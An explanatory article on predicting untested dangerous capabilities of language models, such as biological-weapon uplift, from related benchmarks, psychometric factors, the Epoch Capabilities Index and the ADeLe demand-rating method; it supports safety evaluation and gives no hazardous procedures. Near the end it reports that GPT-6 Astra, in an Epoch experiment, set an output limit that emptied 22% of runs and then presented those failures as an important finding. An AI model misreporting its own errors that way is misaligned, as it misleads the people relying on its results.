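# Predicting untested dangerous capabilities in language models from related skills

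## How related skills are used to judge a model's dangerous capabilities

Large language models are AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs and plan work. Before a new model is released, developers and government institutes usually check whether it has skills that could help someone cause great harm, especially with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems. Evaluators cannot test some of these skills directly. No responsible evaluator will have a model coach an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Carter Musheno notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, that a safe test also cannot fully reproduce a classified network, an advanced laboratory or a real crisis. Evaluators therefore set a safer or cheaper task, called the *proxy task*, and use the result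 to judge the hazardous skill they want to know about, called the *target capability*.

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in laboratory procedures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, even within the experts' own specialities. We would assume that a person with that score could guide a beginner through the work. The question is whether we can assume the same of the model.

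A high score on questions about why experiments fail shows that a model could help a beginner do dangerous work only if four conditions hold. First, the questions must measure what they are meant to measure, which psychologists call *construct validity*. A high score must come from understanding why experiments fail and not from, say, having seen similar questions before. Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI testing, describes this as requiring both that high scores go with high real-world performance and that low scores go with low performance. Second, the model must be able to apply that understanding in a live exchange, where a beginner describes the problem badly and leaves out the detail that matters, as well as to a complete written question. Third, the beginner must do better with the model's advice than with other resources such as the internet, a gain that evaluators call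 *uplift*. Fourth, the gain must be large enough to get the beginner through every stage of the work, because one failed stage ends the attempt.

Judging a dangerous capability from related skills can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a test with one question and one reply may overstate or understate what people can achieve with a model, since a user can question several models for hours and use the answers to refine a plan. The results also depend heavily on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to get a model's best performance.

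Developers use tests of related skills as proxies for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two common methods in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one that it deemed safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, for example, the developer infers that the new model is no riskier. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as hands-on laboratory work, and evaluators test whether the model has it.

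A low score can support a *rule-out*, the argument that a model which fails an easier related task cannot have the target capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model's scores had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training make weapons, and it switched on stricter safeguards. Losing a rule-out is a weaker finding than showing that the danger exists, and Anthropic called the step precautionary. The decision prompted Ho and Berg (2025) to ask, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, how well such tests track the chance that an amateur could build a weapon. Evaluators still use the tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that OpenAI's mid-2026 model scored higher than any the biosecurity group had tested before on three of its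 four knowledge benchmarks.

Using related skills to judge a model's dangerous capabilities borrows from experience with people. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements from survey respondents, who saw how a model had answered one question and estimated how likely it was to get a different one right. For most random pairs of questions, respondents did not change their estimate after seeing the first answer. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. People evidently have a sense of which skills go together, which they developed before language models existed.

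*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. A set of questions works for people if nobody with one of the usual human misconceptions could answer all of them correctly. Using the same questions to test a model's understanding assumes that models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

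### How test scores hang together in people

Psychologists have studied how human skills relate to one another for more than a century, using a statistic called correlation. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when people who do well on one test tend to do well on another, zero when a score on one test doesn't help predict the score on the other, and 1 when each score exactly determines the other. The scores below are invented.

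| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Ben | 70 | 50 | 70 | 63 |
| Carla | 60 | 80 | 80 | 73 |
| Dev | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Emil | 40 | 40 | 50 | 43 |

Each pair of tests here has a correlation of 0.5. When all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold*. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports a real example, in which 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests and all 55 pairs of tests had positive correlations.

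*Factor analysis* is a family of methods that explain many correlated scores by a few unobserved dimensions. One dimension is enough for the table above. Suppose that each test correlates at about 0.71 with a single hidden factor (this correlation is the test's *loading*) and that the rest of each score is specific to that test. Any two tests should then correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, which matches the table. The factor accounts for a share of each test's variation equal to the square of the loading, also about 0.5. This hidden factor is the *general factor*, called *g* in research on people. Because the three loadings are equal, a person's standing on it follows their average score, so Carla comes first and Emil last. Principal component analysis, a related method, would attribute 67% of the variation in the same table to its leading dimension, because it also counts part of what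 is specific to each test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

The human figures are similar to the invented ones. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) summarise research on people that found an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of cognitive tests, with the general factor accounting for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. Other reviews, including *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, put the general factor's share as high as 60%.

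The pattern also appears outside the West. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham, whose abstract is in the Mensa Foundation's *2019-2020 Awards for Excellence in Research winners*, collected 97 sets of test results from 52,340 people in 31 non-Western countries. In 71 of the samples, they found a single factor immediately. In 23 of the other 26, they found several factors that themselves reduced to one. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average. Fradera (2018) cautions in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that “general intelligence” is a human universal* that analysts must choose a rule for when to stop extracting factors, and that the choice affects how many they find. Warne and Burningham used two such rules.

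Even when a correlation of 0.5 is well established for a group, it predicts individual scores only loosely. In the table, the best guess at someone's arithmetic score is the average of 60 plus half the amount by which their vocabulary score exceeds the vocabulary average. This gives 70 for Ana, which is her actual score, and 60 for Carla, who scored 80. The 20-point difference is Carla's *residual*, the part of her score that the predictor leaves unexplained. Across all five people, vocabulary accounts for a quarter of the variation in arithmetic scores.

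*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the hierarchy of abilities that most researchers now use, with the general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities beneath it and narrow ones at the base. Ilić and Gignac count about 16 broad abilities in the current version, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. They include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. Specialised knowledge of a field, such as European history or programming, is a separate broad ability that would include textbook virology. Tests of the same broad ability usually correlate more strongly with one another than with other tests, so a good proxy task should be closely related to the target.

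### Why people's scores correlate

The figures do not explain themselves, and psychologists have three main accounts of them.

The oldest explanation for why scores on different mental tests correlate is that they share a common cause. Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who first described the pattern in 1904, thought *g* was a real property of a person that contributes to every kind of mental work. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare this view to a set of mediocre thermometers read in many places. Factor analysis of the readings would recover one dimension, temperature, which does affect every reading. Their main objection is that after a century of work, researchers still don't agree on what the mental counterpart of temperature is. Brain size, working memory and processing speed have all been proposed.

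The second account attributes the correlations between tests to overlap rather than a single cause. Any two tests draw on some of the same elementary processes, and the more they share, the more their scores correlate. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* outlines a recent version, in which a small number of control processes, such as holding back a habitual response or shifting between tasks, limit performance on many tests at once. Critics reply that some very narrow tests are strongly related to *g*, and that some obviously similar ones, like repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that those observations are robust.

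Van der Maas and colleagues themselves developed the third account, mutualism, in which skills help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier to learn, and better reasoning helps with new words. In their mathematical model, each skill grows towards its own ceiling, and the other skills add to its growth. Even if a person's ceilings are unrelated to one another, the finished skills come out positively correlated. The general factor would then summarise the skills without causing them, as an economic index summarises how a set of companies is doing. Gilles Gignac has objected that *g* looks stable from the age of three, when skills have had little time to help each other. Some direct evidence favours mutualism, though. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice,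 about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary.

Correlations alone cannot show which account is right. Van der Maas and colleagues show that a mutualism model in which all the skills help each other equally implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single general factor with equal loadings. But the accounts imply different predictions for untested tasks. If there is a common cause, a high scorer should do well on any new task that draws on it. If the correlations come from overlap, high scores predict success only to the extent that the new task shares processes with the old ones. Under mutualism, they predict success on skills that developed alongside the tested ones.

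### Skills learned in bundles

Suppose that a virologist's score on a written test were linked to their skill in guiding a beginner only by a correlation of 0.5, and that both followed a bell curve. If a virologist beat 94% of their colleagues on the test, our best guess would be that they were better than about 78% of them at guiding a beginner, with nearly one chance in five that they were below average. That is some evidence of skill, but far less than most people would read into the score, so correlation between the two abilities does not explain why the test result is so persuasive.

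The rest of the confidence comes from how people acquire expertise. A person who can explain why a cell culture died has usually had cultures die in their own work. Virologists learn theory in the same years that they learn to handle samples, prevent contamination and notice when something looks wrong, under supervisors who correct them. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that comes with practice and is hard to put into words. The exam doesn't need to measure this knowledge, because a person who scores well has probably been through the training that teaches it.

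People often have related skills because their courses and careers teach them together, but even a person can have one without the other. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a report on a laboratory trial by the research nonprofit Active Site, compares the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work to the gap between memorising a driver's manual and driving. The written test is still a fair sign that an ordinary learner can drive, because most people who study for it also take lessons, but it would be no evidence that someone who had read every manual and never sat in a car could drive.

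A language model can learn the written part of virology without the years of lab work that a human expert would have had. How much this matters depends on how much of the practical knowledge has been written down. Papers, protocols and discussions of failed experiments contain a good deal of it, so a model may well have picked up advice that a student would get only from a supervisor. But a model's exam score is weaker evidence of its other laboratory skills than a person's would be. For the same reason, failing at one skill is weaker evidence that a model lacks the others. A virologist who could not read a photograph of a laboratory result would be a poor guide to anything else in the laboratory, but a model with the same defect might give sound advice once the user described the photograph in words.

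Findings about correlated abilities in humans may not apply to models. Models' skills may correlate because they share a common cause, rely on overlapping processes, or support each other during training, but research on people cannot establish that they do. Models' scores can also correlate for reasons with no close human parallel. Krakauer notes that models are not independent draws from a population, whereas the people in a psychological study roughly are. Developers build each model to improve on its predecessors, train most of them on overlapping text, and tune them against tests the developers already know.

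### Three questions about models

Whether evaluators may reason from proxy to target therefore breaks up into three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between models' scores on different tests, both above the usual human range.

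Models' scores on different tasks could rise and fall together and still group differently from people's, so that two tasks whose scores are closely related in people are much less closely related in models. Comparing models with human experts also requires a stricter condition, which psychologists call *measurement invariance*. The test must relate to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes the use of human tests on AI, treats this as a necessary condition for comparing populations. In the simplest version, a score is a starting level, plus a loading times the ability, plus noise, and the starting level and the loading must be the same for people and models. For example, a model and a virologist might be able to guide a beginner equally well, while the model scores 20 points higher on the written questions because it has read more papers.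 The starting levels then differ by 20 points, and a ranking against virologists overstates the model's ability by that much.

Whether the pattern extends to an untested task is among the unsolved problems that Open Philanthropy wants to fund work on. It describes predicting important capabilities from simpler tests as the most ambitious use of such research. A new task has its own loading on the general factor, which nobody can calculate without scores on that task. Existing scores are compatible with a loading of 0.9, which would mean the general factor accounts for 81% of the variance in models' scores on that task, and with a loading of 0.3, which would mean it accounts for 9%.

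Even a high loading would only help evaluators rank the models, and they need to know whether the best model is good enough to get a beginner through the work. Every model could fail at that, or every one could succeed, without changing the correlations among the other tests. Evaluators also leave tasks untested because they are dangerous, slow, expensive or physical, while the tests behind the published correlations are mostly harmless, quick, cheap and written, so the target capability is unlikely to be typical of the skills used to predict it.

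## The case that general capability predicts untested skills

Researchers who would predict a hazardous skill from a model's general capability argue that models' scores on different tests rise and fall together very regularly, so a model's overall level gives a good estimate of its score on a test it has never taken. This argument doesn't require models to resemble people. If the researchers are right, evaluators could learn a lot about a target capability from a few dozen harmless benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), many of which someone else has already run. In one version of the argument, researchers give each model a single number. In the other, they rate what a task demands and compare those demands with a profile of the model's abilities.

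### One number for each model

The best-known single measure of general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad capability that helps with many tasks, not any specific skill. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

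Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model one number for its capability, C, and every benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and its graph is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI explains that models well below that point score about what guessing would earn and models well above it score close to 100%, so the benchmark distinguishes between models only in the middle of the curve. If the questions are all about equally hard, the middle is steep, and scores climb from almost nothing to almost full marks over a narrow range of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test with a wide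 mix of difficulties covers a wider range of models but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

The OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics competition. A difficulty of 138 and a slope of 0.3 give a curve that passes within about ten percentage points of most of the scores in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, has an index of 143.5, so the formula predicts a score of σ(0.3 × (143.5 − 138)), or 84%. The model scored 82%. For the original GPT-4, which has an index of 125.7, the same curve predicts 2%. GPT-4 scored 1%, although it scored 92% on GSM8K, an easier set of school problems.

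The curve is less accurate for three models that all have an index of about 138.6. It predicts 54% for each, but Claude Opus 4.1 in its standard mode scored 40%, o3-mini scored 64%, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%, a range of 33 points on one test. Elicitation can also change a single skill a lot while barely changing the general estimate. When Claude Opus 4.1 was allowed 27,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), its score on the test rose to 69%, while its index rose by only two points.

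To find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them together until the formula came as close as possible to the real scores. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but these sets of benchmarks overlapped enough to compare the models, just as two chess players who have never met can be ranked through opponents they share. The researchers dropped any model with three or fewer scores.

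On average, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The researchers fitted the formula to these same scores, so the percentages measure how well one number summarises known results. We should expect forecasts of new results to be less accurate.

Some of the general index's prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index implied and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predicted scores and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different strengths. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and computer security. In *GPT-6 Astra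 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general index of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. A software index of 167 means that the model does as well on software benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general index of 167. An evaluator could use a field's index to correct a general estimate, but only if the model has already taken some tests in that field.

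The defenders' case is stronger when the number predicts a different kind of measurement. The research group METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability number to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both figures. On the remaining models, the number accounted for 85% of the variation. When they used single benchmarks instead, the median for the 18 with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 97%, but only about ten models had both scores, and a line can easily fit so few points.

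That comparison is a good reason to use a general index instead of one carefully chosen proxy task. Every test has quirks, and a developer may have trained its model for any one test. Averaging over dozens of tests reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. Epoch AI warns that training for popular benchmarks can raise a model's index above its real capability, and it sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do this more aggressively.

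Epoch AI has also calculated rank correlations among 17 benchmarks, which measure how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73. When Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This implies that a test from another field is almost as good a guide to an untested skill as a test from the same field. Part of the agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, since a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test.

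Suppose models' scores in two fields correlate at 0.7 and follow bell curves. If a model beats 94% of other models on one test, our best guess is that it beats about 86% of them on the other, with about a one in sixteen chance that it is below average. For the virologist whose two skills correlated at 0.5, the figures were 78% and nearly one in five. By this measure, scores predict a model's other scores better than they predict a person's.

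### Forecasting later models from earlier ones

Evaluators need to judge new models, so the index would help them most if a relationship found in older models still held for the next one.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto arranged published scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and applied principal component analysis. The leading component is the weighted average of the columns that spreads the models out as much as possible. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), it explained around 80% of the variance in scores. Ruan and colleagues kept the top three components and fitted S-shaped curves to predict scores on other tests from them. Using simple written benchmarks, they could predict how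 well models such as GPT-4 would do as *agents*, meaning models that work through many steps with tools. An evaluator would similarly like to use a safe written test to predict how well a model would do on a dangerous practical task.

Pimpale and colleagues measured the errors of such forecasts with *backtests*, in which a forecaster uses only the data available at some past date and compares the forecast with what happened next. They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and divided them by release date into four groups. They fitted a curve to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. When they predicted a benchmark, they calculated the leading component without it, so that the benchmark's scores were not part of the measure used to predict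 them.

Predictions from the leading component had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points (measured as root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to big misses). The researchers also tried ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Predictions from those ratings had an error of 8.0 points, compared with 10.2 for the amount of computation used in training and 14.6 for the release date alone. The ratings result supports the view that general capability predicts untested skills, because ratings based on whatever visitors chose to ask predicted exam scores nearly as well as other exam scores did.

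Predicting the scores of models that don't exist yet is harder, because the forecaster must also estimate how capable they will be. Pimpale and colleagues used a straight line to predict the leading component from release date, then used the S-curve to convert the component to a score. For models that set a new record on release, the typical error was 8.2 points, or 9.5 points with the website ratings in place of the component. Predicting the score directly from the date gave an error of 12.5 points. The data included few record-setting models, and some of the forecast periods were as short as two months.

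They then applied the method with website ratings to three agent benchmarks. For January 2026 they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with simple tools and prompts, and 87% with the best available ones. On Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they forecast a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert. They expected models to reach the expert level around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. None of the six benchmarks in the backtests involved agents, so we can't judge these three forecasts by the backtest errors of seven to ten points.

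Elicitation made a bigger difference than the errors in the backtests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up, and 62% with the best public set-up for the same model. Even with an accurate curve, a forecast fitted to results from the simple set-up would be nearly 30 percentage points too low for a determined user with better tools.

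*Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, came closest to applying the argument to a hazard. It tested whether benchmarks that developers present as tests of safety measure anything apart from general capability, by correlating each one with the leading component of scores on ordinary benchmarks. One of the safety benchmarks was WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help someone carry out biological, chemical or computer attacks. WMDP scores rose closely with general capability. This directly supports the general index, since harmless tests predicted which models knew more hazardous facts. But WMDP is a written exam, like most of the tests behind the component, and was itself designed as a proxy. It cannot show that general capability predicts whether a model could help a beginner use those facts.

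### A task with no scores

In all these studies, some models had already taken the test whose scores the researchers wanted to predict. Pimpale and colleagues left a benchmark out when they calculated the leading component, but they still needed older models' scores on it to fit the S-curve. The ECI also requires earlier scores, so it can be used to estimate a new model's likely performance on an old benchmark. For a task that no model has attempted, the formula lacks values for the difficulty and the slope.

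The missing values for a task can change the predicted score a great deal. Suppose a model has an index of 145 and a dangerous task has a slope of 0.3. The formula gives the model a score of 89% if the task's difficulty is 138, but 18% if it is 150. Measuring the model's general capability more precisely would not narrow this gap, because that capability is the same in both cases.

Results from models that all fail don't help much either. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because almost every model tested on them is on the flat bottom part of the curve. Evaluators can't tell from near-zero scores whether the next model will pass a test or whether models will keep failing it for years. If they overestimate the difficulty of a dangerous task for this reason, they will underestimate the next model's ability to do it.

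The index also offers no natural way to compare models with people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and close to chance on expert-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single number cannot rank people and models correctly on both. Evaluators therefore could not find the level at which models become dangerous by giving a virologist an index score of, say, 150 and waiting for models to pass it.

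A defender could answer that someone who understands the dangerous task can judge how hard it is compared with tasks that models have attempted. The second version of the argument turns that judgement into a procedure.

### Matching demands with abilities

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues demonstrated a method called ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with demand levels", on 15 language models and 63 tasks. They chose 18 dimensions in advance, drawing on research in psychology and AI, rather than extracting abilities from correlations between scores. The dimensions include attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning, knowledge of different sciences and how unusual a task is.

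The researchers first wrote a rubric for each dimension, describing what a question at each level requires. Level 0 means the question makes no demand of that kind. A language model then uses the rubrics to give every question 18 ratings. The model need not be able to answer a question to judge what it requires.

The researchers next give the questions to the model under study. For each dimension, they plot how often the model succeeds at each level of demand. The success rate normally falls as demand rises, and the model's ability on that dimension is the level at which the rate reaches 50%. The 18 abilities form a profile, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) likens to a fingerprint.

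The researchers predict the result on a new question by rating its demands and comparing them with the model's abilities. Suppose a question has a demand of 4 for scientific knowledge, 3 for reasoning and 4 for recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. A model with abilities of 4.5, 4 and 2.5 on those dimensions will probably get it wrong, because it falls well short on the last. Comparing averages would miss this problem, because the model's average ability equals the question's average demand. In practice, a statistical program learns from the model's past successes and failures which combinations of demands the model can handle, and returns a probability of success.

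The ADeLe Team measured how good these predictions were with a statistic called AUROC. It is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The average across the 15 models was 0.82 for new questions from tasks the program had seen before and 0.80 for new questions from tasks it had never seen.

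| Model | New questions, familiar tasks | New questions, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Accuracy hardly fell on unfamiliar tasks. This is the best evidence in the defenders' favour, because an evaluator of dangerous capabilities has to predict success on unfamiliar tasks, which the ECI cannot do without scores. Still, an AUROC of 0.80 means that the program ranks a wrong answer above a right one in one of every five such pairs. A program could also rank the questions well while making every probability too high, but ADeLe's probabilities on unfamiliar tasks differed from the actual success rates by about two percentage points on average. The average difference was between seven and eight points for a language model that the researchers had trained to make the same predictions.

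The unfamiliar tasks were still ordinary benchmark tasks, with written questions and answers that someone could mark. The models are also old now. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that it developed this version of the method before March 2025 and that much more capable models and agents have appeared since. It has asked other researchers to help extend the method.

Evaluators can also rate the demands of a proxy task's questions to check whether the task measures what its name suggests. The ADeLe Team listed the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks was supposed to measure and the abilities it did measure. The two lists overlapped most for SciBench, but even there only 40% of the listed abilities appeared on both. For nine benchmarks, including a test of medical calculations, the lists had no abilities in common. Before relying on a high score in laboratory troubleshooting, an evaluator could use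 the same check to see whether the questions demand diagnosis or mainly recall.

### The objection to factor analysis

The ADeLe Team thinks that factor analysis and similar methods are the wrong tools for models, because they detect an ability only if the subjects differ in it. If every model of a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability explains none of the differences between their scores, so no factor for it appears. This causes little trouble in studies of people, because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists have spent decades assembling varied tests. But models change every few months, and most collections of benchmarks are weighted heavily towards mathematics and reasoning. The team thinks these two conditions explain why researchers disagree about how many factors models have.

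The objection is serious for dangerous capabilities. Suppose that guiding a beginner through laboratory work takes some skill that no current model has. Factor analysis of today's scores would not detect that skill, and a general index would keep rising as models improved at everything else. If all recent models had the skill, the index would not show that either. A rubric written in advance would at least list the skill as something to check.

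The team also criticises the ECI for depending on which other models and benchmarks are in the collection. Epoch's own figures for Claude Fable 5.1 differ slightly. Lee's comparison gives 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give 166 on 23 October. Epoch says that values may shift slightly as new results come in, even for models with no new scores. A two-point change is harmless for tracking progress over several years, but it would matter more if a safety rule applied to every model above 165.

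Ho and colleagues would accept part of this. They say that a single number cannot fully describe a model, and that they chose one because it was the simplest thing to try. ADeLe also depends on someone's choice of 18 dimensions, so it misses any ability that nobody thought to include, just as factor analysis misses an ability that every model shares. The ADeLe team replies that the initial list matters less than checking whether it predicts real results, but evaluators usually cannot make that check for a dangerous task.

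### Applying ADeLe to a hazardous task

An evaluator could rate the demands of a dangerous procedure without asking any model to carry it out, but somebody would still have to describe the procedure in enough detail to rate it. That description would be hazardous, as would the records of the language model that applied the rubrics. The work would probably need to be done on secure computers, with specialists checking the ratings.

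The rubrics would also need to cover what makes the task hard. The existing ones describe the demands of written questions, but coaching a beginner involves asking for details the beginner left out, noticing when they have misunderstood an instruction, and drawing on tacit knowledge. Researchers would need to pair rubrics for these skills with harmless tasks, such as coaching a student through a routine cell culture, to test whether models fail more often on tasks with higher ratings.

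Those harmless tasks would have to be as demanding as the dangerous one. If the hazardous step rates 5 for tacit knowledge and the model has been tested only on tasks rated 3 or lower, any prediction of its success at 5 extrapolates beyond the evidence. Evaluators could fill the gap with difficult but legitimate laboratory problems, although these are expensive to write and mark.

Finally, ADeLe predicts success on one question at a time, but building a weapon or carrying out an intrusion takes many steps. Suppose a project has ten steps, the model's advice has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If the true figure for each step is 85%, the chance falls to about 20%. An error of five points per step, which would be excellent by the standards of these forecasts, becomes an error of 15 points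 for the project. Real attackers can repeat a failed step, which raises the chance of success, and one misunderstanding can spoil several steps. An evaluator would have to estimate both effects separately.

### The index and Epoch's own work

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on what its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Epoch can judge this work unusually well because it does the work itself. Each task has a list of requirements that Epoch would expect an employee to meet, and the score is the percentage that the model met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

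Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, both averaging 65%. Their indices were also close, so a forecast from general capability would have been about right. The models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark with fixed questions and answers is unlikely to catch a mistake like that.

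In November, Epoch tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

That result is consistent with the case for general capability, because a model can have the highest index so far and still not be capable enough for every job. A forecast requires knowing how difficult the work is as well as how capable the model is, and Epoch could learn the difficulty only by setting the tasks and grading the results. Even similar tasks differed in difficulty. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. But when the same model had to design a graphic in Epoch's style from examples, it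 included too much information for the graphic to be clear.

A high average across many fields can also hide a weakness in one. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, computer security, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering.

An evaluator can still use a general index to see that the newest models are far ahead of those released two years earlier, and that it would be unwise to assume they lack a skill merely because older models did. The index is much less useful for deciding whether a given model has reached a particular threshold. If the threshold for some dangerous task were 60% on a test like the OTIS Mock AIME, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash would be above it and Claude Opus 4.1 would be below it, even though all three have an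 index of about 138.6.

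## The case that expectations formed on people mislead about models

Our ideas about what a high score implies, and about which tasks are harder than others, come from experience with people. Sceptics of a general index argue that this experience misleads us about models, however many benchmarks we average. Defenders of the index would instead treat the differences between equally rated models as noise around a useful estimate.

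### Does AI have an IQ?

The broadest version of the argument dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. It runs roughly as follows.

1. In people, a few test results say something about how easily a person will learn almost any other skill. If models had a comparable general ability, we could use it to predict what the next model will be able to do.
2. Models have acquired skills in an order that nobody expected. People once took chess and logic for the summit of thought, then art and language, and machines became very good at each without acquiring everything else. The models of 2023 wrote rhyming verse but could not count the letter "i" in "inconspicuous".
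3. Tests built for people do not help, because their designers tuned them to measure human skills.
4. New skills increasingly come from extra training, added software and outside tools, so "the model" is a moving object with no fixed level of ability.
5. Models therefore have no IQ, and we can't count on noticing a dangerous capability in time by watching a general level rise.

Critics replied that the first step sets too high a standard for a general factor. A general factor requires only that models which improve at one task tend to improve at many others, not that we can predict which skill will come next. The critics see the surprises of GPT-3 as evidence for a general factor, since many skills improved together while the developers were working on something else. Theirs is the stronger argument, because Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks would be very odd if models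 had no general dimension.

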